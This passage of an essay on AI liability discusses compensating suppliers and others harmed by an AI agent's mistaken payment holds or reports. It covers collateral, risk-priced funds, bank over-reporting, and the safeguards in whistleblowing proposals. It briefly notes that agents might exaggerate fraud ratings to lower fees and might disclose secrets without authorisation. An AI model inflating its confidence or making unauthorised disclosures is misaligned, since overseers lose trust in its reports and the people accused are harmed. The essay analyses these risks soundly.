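Nobody lied in the payment case. The supplier's new bank details looked suspicious, but companies change banks for ordinary reasons, and the supplier should not lose its claim to compensation for doing so. Its claim would be weaker if it had ignored two requests to confirm the details.

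The manufacturer has a further reason to pay because the agent was protecting the manufacturer's money. The same reasoning favors using public funds when a system protects the public. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that few scholars want the state to fund all compensation for AI harms, except where a government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. A school district that installs a gun detector seems to qualify. Taxpayers in Baltimore County therefore have a much better reason to pay for Taki Allen's therapy than to pay the supplier.

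### An AI system with money of its own

Some proposals would give AI systems assets that a court could take. Roman law offers an old model for this, since it let a slave manage a separate fund called the *peculium*. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) discusses the *peculium* as an early form of limited liability but doubts that laws about slavery make a good precedent.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, prefer the example of ships, which a court can seize and sell to pay for the damage they caused, even if the owner is out of reach. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its operating funds. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents post cryptocurrency as collateral, but only as a later addition to liability for the people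 who create or operate them.

These ideas are useful for agents that have no owner. The payment agent has a business behind it, and any collateral would have to come from the manufacturer or developer, who would in effect be paying in advance. That could still reassure suppliers, much as a bond protects the other side when a court grants an injunction, but one mistake would use up $30,000 of collateral. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a worse possibility, in which victims sue AI systems that have no assets while the companies that profit from them escape liability. An agent's money should therefore supplement its owner's liability, not replace it.

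### Three thousand dollars a hold

A common fund could spread the cost among everyone who uses such agents. In the payment case, a charge of $3,000 on each of a hundred holds would cover the $300,000 that the ten mistaken ones cost honest suppliers. The manufacturers would still save far more than they paid, since each hold prevents an average loss of $180,000.

The charge could not stay at $3,000 if the evidence were weaker. A manufacturer that paid only this amount would hold any invoice with more than a 1.5% chance of fraud, because 0.015 × $200,000 is $3,000. Nearly all of those weaker holds would be mistakes, and the fund would run out. If *p* is the chance of fraud, the charge should instead be:

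(1 − *p*) × $30,000

This charge is $3,000 when the chance of fraud is 90%, and $24,000 when it is 20%. It also restores the 13% threshold. But it gives agents a reason to exaggerate, because rating the invoice at 99% would cut the charge to $300. The fund would have to compare each agent's ratings with how the invoices turned out, and charge more if one in ten of the invoices it rated at 99% proved genuine.

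Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose funds of roughly this kind, modelled on the schemes that protect bank deposits. AI companies would contribute in advance according to risk, and people who accepted compensation would give up their right to sue. The funds would mainly cover harm that nobody could have foreseen. Harm from false alarms is foreseeable when their rate is known, but the supplier might still qualify because the funds would also help people for whom a lawsuit is too expensive or complicated.

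They would not charge users. They discuss the legal scholar Tracy Pearl's plan for a fund for victims of self-driving car crashes. Pearl would tax both buyers and sellers because both benefit. Her approach suits the payment case better, since the manufacturer gets most of the protection and decides how often to use the agent.

Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a state-backed fund for harm that occurs while companies test AI under a regulator's supervision. The fund would be modelled on programmes that compensate people for vaccine injuries regardless of fault. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that such programmes deliver 85% of damages to victims. That is encouraging, but vaccine programmes cover a fairly narrow range of injuries, and false alarms vary much more.

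The $3,000 figure rests on four assumptions: the agent's estimates are accurate, its mistakes are independent of one another, every mistaken hold costs $30,000, and money can make up for the loss. Even if all four are true, the fund needs a reserve, because about one time in fifty, a hundred holds would include at least seventeen mistakes, which would cost $510,000 or more.

Mistakes by copies of the same system are often correlated. Suppose a bank changes the format of its account numbers, and the agent starts treating every invoice in the new format as a forgery. If this costs 500 honest suppliers $30,000 each, the fund needs $15 million, as much as it would collect from 5,000 ordinary holds. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* suggests adapting the approach used for nuclear energy, where private insurers pay first, national funds cover more, and states cooperate to provide a last guarantee.

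A hold might also bankrupt a small supplier. If that would cost $1 million, holding a $200,000 payment would be better only if the chance of fraud were above about 83%. Harm to reputation is even harder to price. If the agent shared its suspicion with the supplier's other customers, they might quietly take their business elsewhere, and the supplier might never be able to prove why. When a step could do such damage, requiring stronger evidence before the agent takes it is better than relying on compensation afterwards.

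### Too obedient or too nervous

People who want AI systems to refuse dangerous requests may worry that charging for mistaken refusals would lead developers to build systems that do whatever a user asks. This worry largely doesn't apply in the payment case, because the manufacturer is itself exposed to fraud, but in other cases the harm from obeying often falls on strangers.

Suppose an AI agent handles orders for a chemical company and estimates from its evidence a 5% chance that a buyer is planning a poisoning. Blocking the order would cost an honest buyer $10,000. If the company has to pay for mistaken blocks, each block costs it an average of 0.95 × $10,000, or $9,500. Filling the order costs it nothing unless a court later holds it responsible for any deaths. The company is in much the same position as a teacher who suspects abuse, and here too a fund should compensate the honest buyer.

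Protecting the company completely would create the opposite problem. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) analyses banks that must report suspected money laundering. The law fines them for laundering they fail to report, but not for reporting honest customers. Suppose a transfer has a 1% chance of being criminal, investigators would discover an unreported crime 20% of the time, and the fine is $1 million. Not reporting the transfer would cost the bank $2,000 on average (0.01 × 0.2 × $1 million). If a report costs $50 to write, the bank will report this transfer and almost everything else, so investigators won't be able to tell which reports matter.

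Takáts found a pattern consistent with this in the United States, where the number of bank reports kept rising after 1999 while money laundering prosecutions fell. One remedy is a smaller fine. Another is a fee for each report, which would have to exceed $1,950 in this example. The government could return the fees to the banks as a group, so the fee would discourage weak reports without making banking more expensive overall.

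More pressure does not always produce worse reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The size of the penalty and the quality of supervision probably both matter.

A sensible compromise is to make an AI developer's immunity conditional. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that laws protecting human whistleblowers tend to require that a report concern an appropriate subject and follow an established procedure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes giving AI companies immunity in return for independent audits and disclosure. A developer could likewise keep its immunity only while it publishes how often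 its system raises false alarms. False alarms would then damage the developer's reputation, but the people they harm would still need a compensation fund.

### Checking a machine's report

A false report costs the least to compensate when somebody stops it in time. The separate whistleblowing proposal by Slavkovik and colleagues requires approved channels, a consistency check, legitimate access to the information, and a serious allegation. An agent that disclosed secrets without meeting these conditions would have made an unauthorised disclosure, and the institution could impose a sanction.

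The institution would also replace the reporter's name with a pseudonym, restrict who could see the disclosed material, and log every attempt to look up the real name. Restricting access helps the accused too, because a false allegation does less damage if only a few investigators have read it. The proposal covers reports about the company that makes or deploys the agent. It treats reports about users separately, as exceptions to confidentiality, to avoid "random snitching".

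The consistency check is fairly weak, because a false claim could pass it when there is little evidence either way. A stronger check would look for evidence that the claim is true. If only 30% of an agent's reports were right, as with the teachers, the 700 false ones in every thousand would again cost $14 million. A review that stopped 80% of them before anyone acted would cut this to $2.8 million. The people harmed by the remaining 140 would still need compensation, and the reviewers would have to take care not to discard true reports.

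### What the system itself can do

An AI system cannot pay compensation, but it can do a lot to limit the amount owed, mainly by choosing reversible steps. Holding a payment is better than cancelling the contract, and a short hold is better than a long one. Suppose the supplier's loss grows by $1,000 a day over thirty days. If the agent can determine whether there is fraud in four days, a mistaken hold costs $4,000, and holding is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above about 2%. A report to the police is much harder to reverse, so it requires much better evidence.

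When the agent acts, it should also record what it checked, what it could not check and how confident it was. The Financial Conduct Authority expects payment firms to record the grounds for each delay, how long it lasted and whether the payment eventually went through. These records let a court or a fund distinguish a reasonable mistake from a careless one. *Acting with AI* (2026) adds that missing evidence is not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logs. If the manufacturer's system kept no record of its checks, the supplier should not lose a claim for being unable to prove what happened.

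British firms must normally tell the payer about a delay by the end of the next business day, give the reason and explain what they need to decide. The payment agent should also tell the supplier, which is most likely to have the missing proof. It should use contact details the manufacturer already had on file, because those on a suspicious invoice might belong to a fraudster.

Once the agent confirms that the invoice is valid, it should release the money immediately, ask the supplier what the delay cost, and send the answer with its records to someone who can approve compensation. It should also correct any warning it has passed on. If it told the manufacturer's bank that the supplier's account looked fraudulent, the bank may block the payment unless the agent withdraws the warning.
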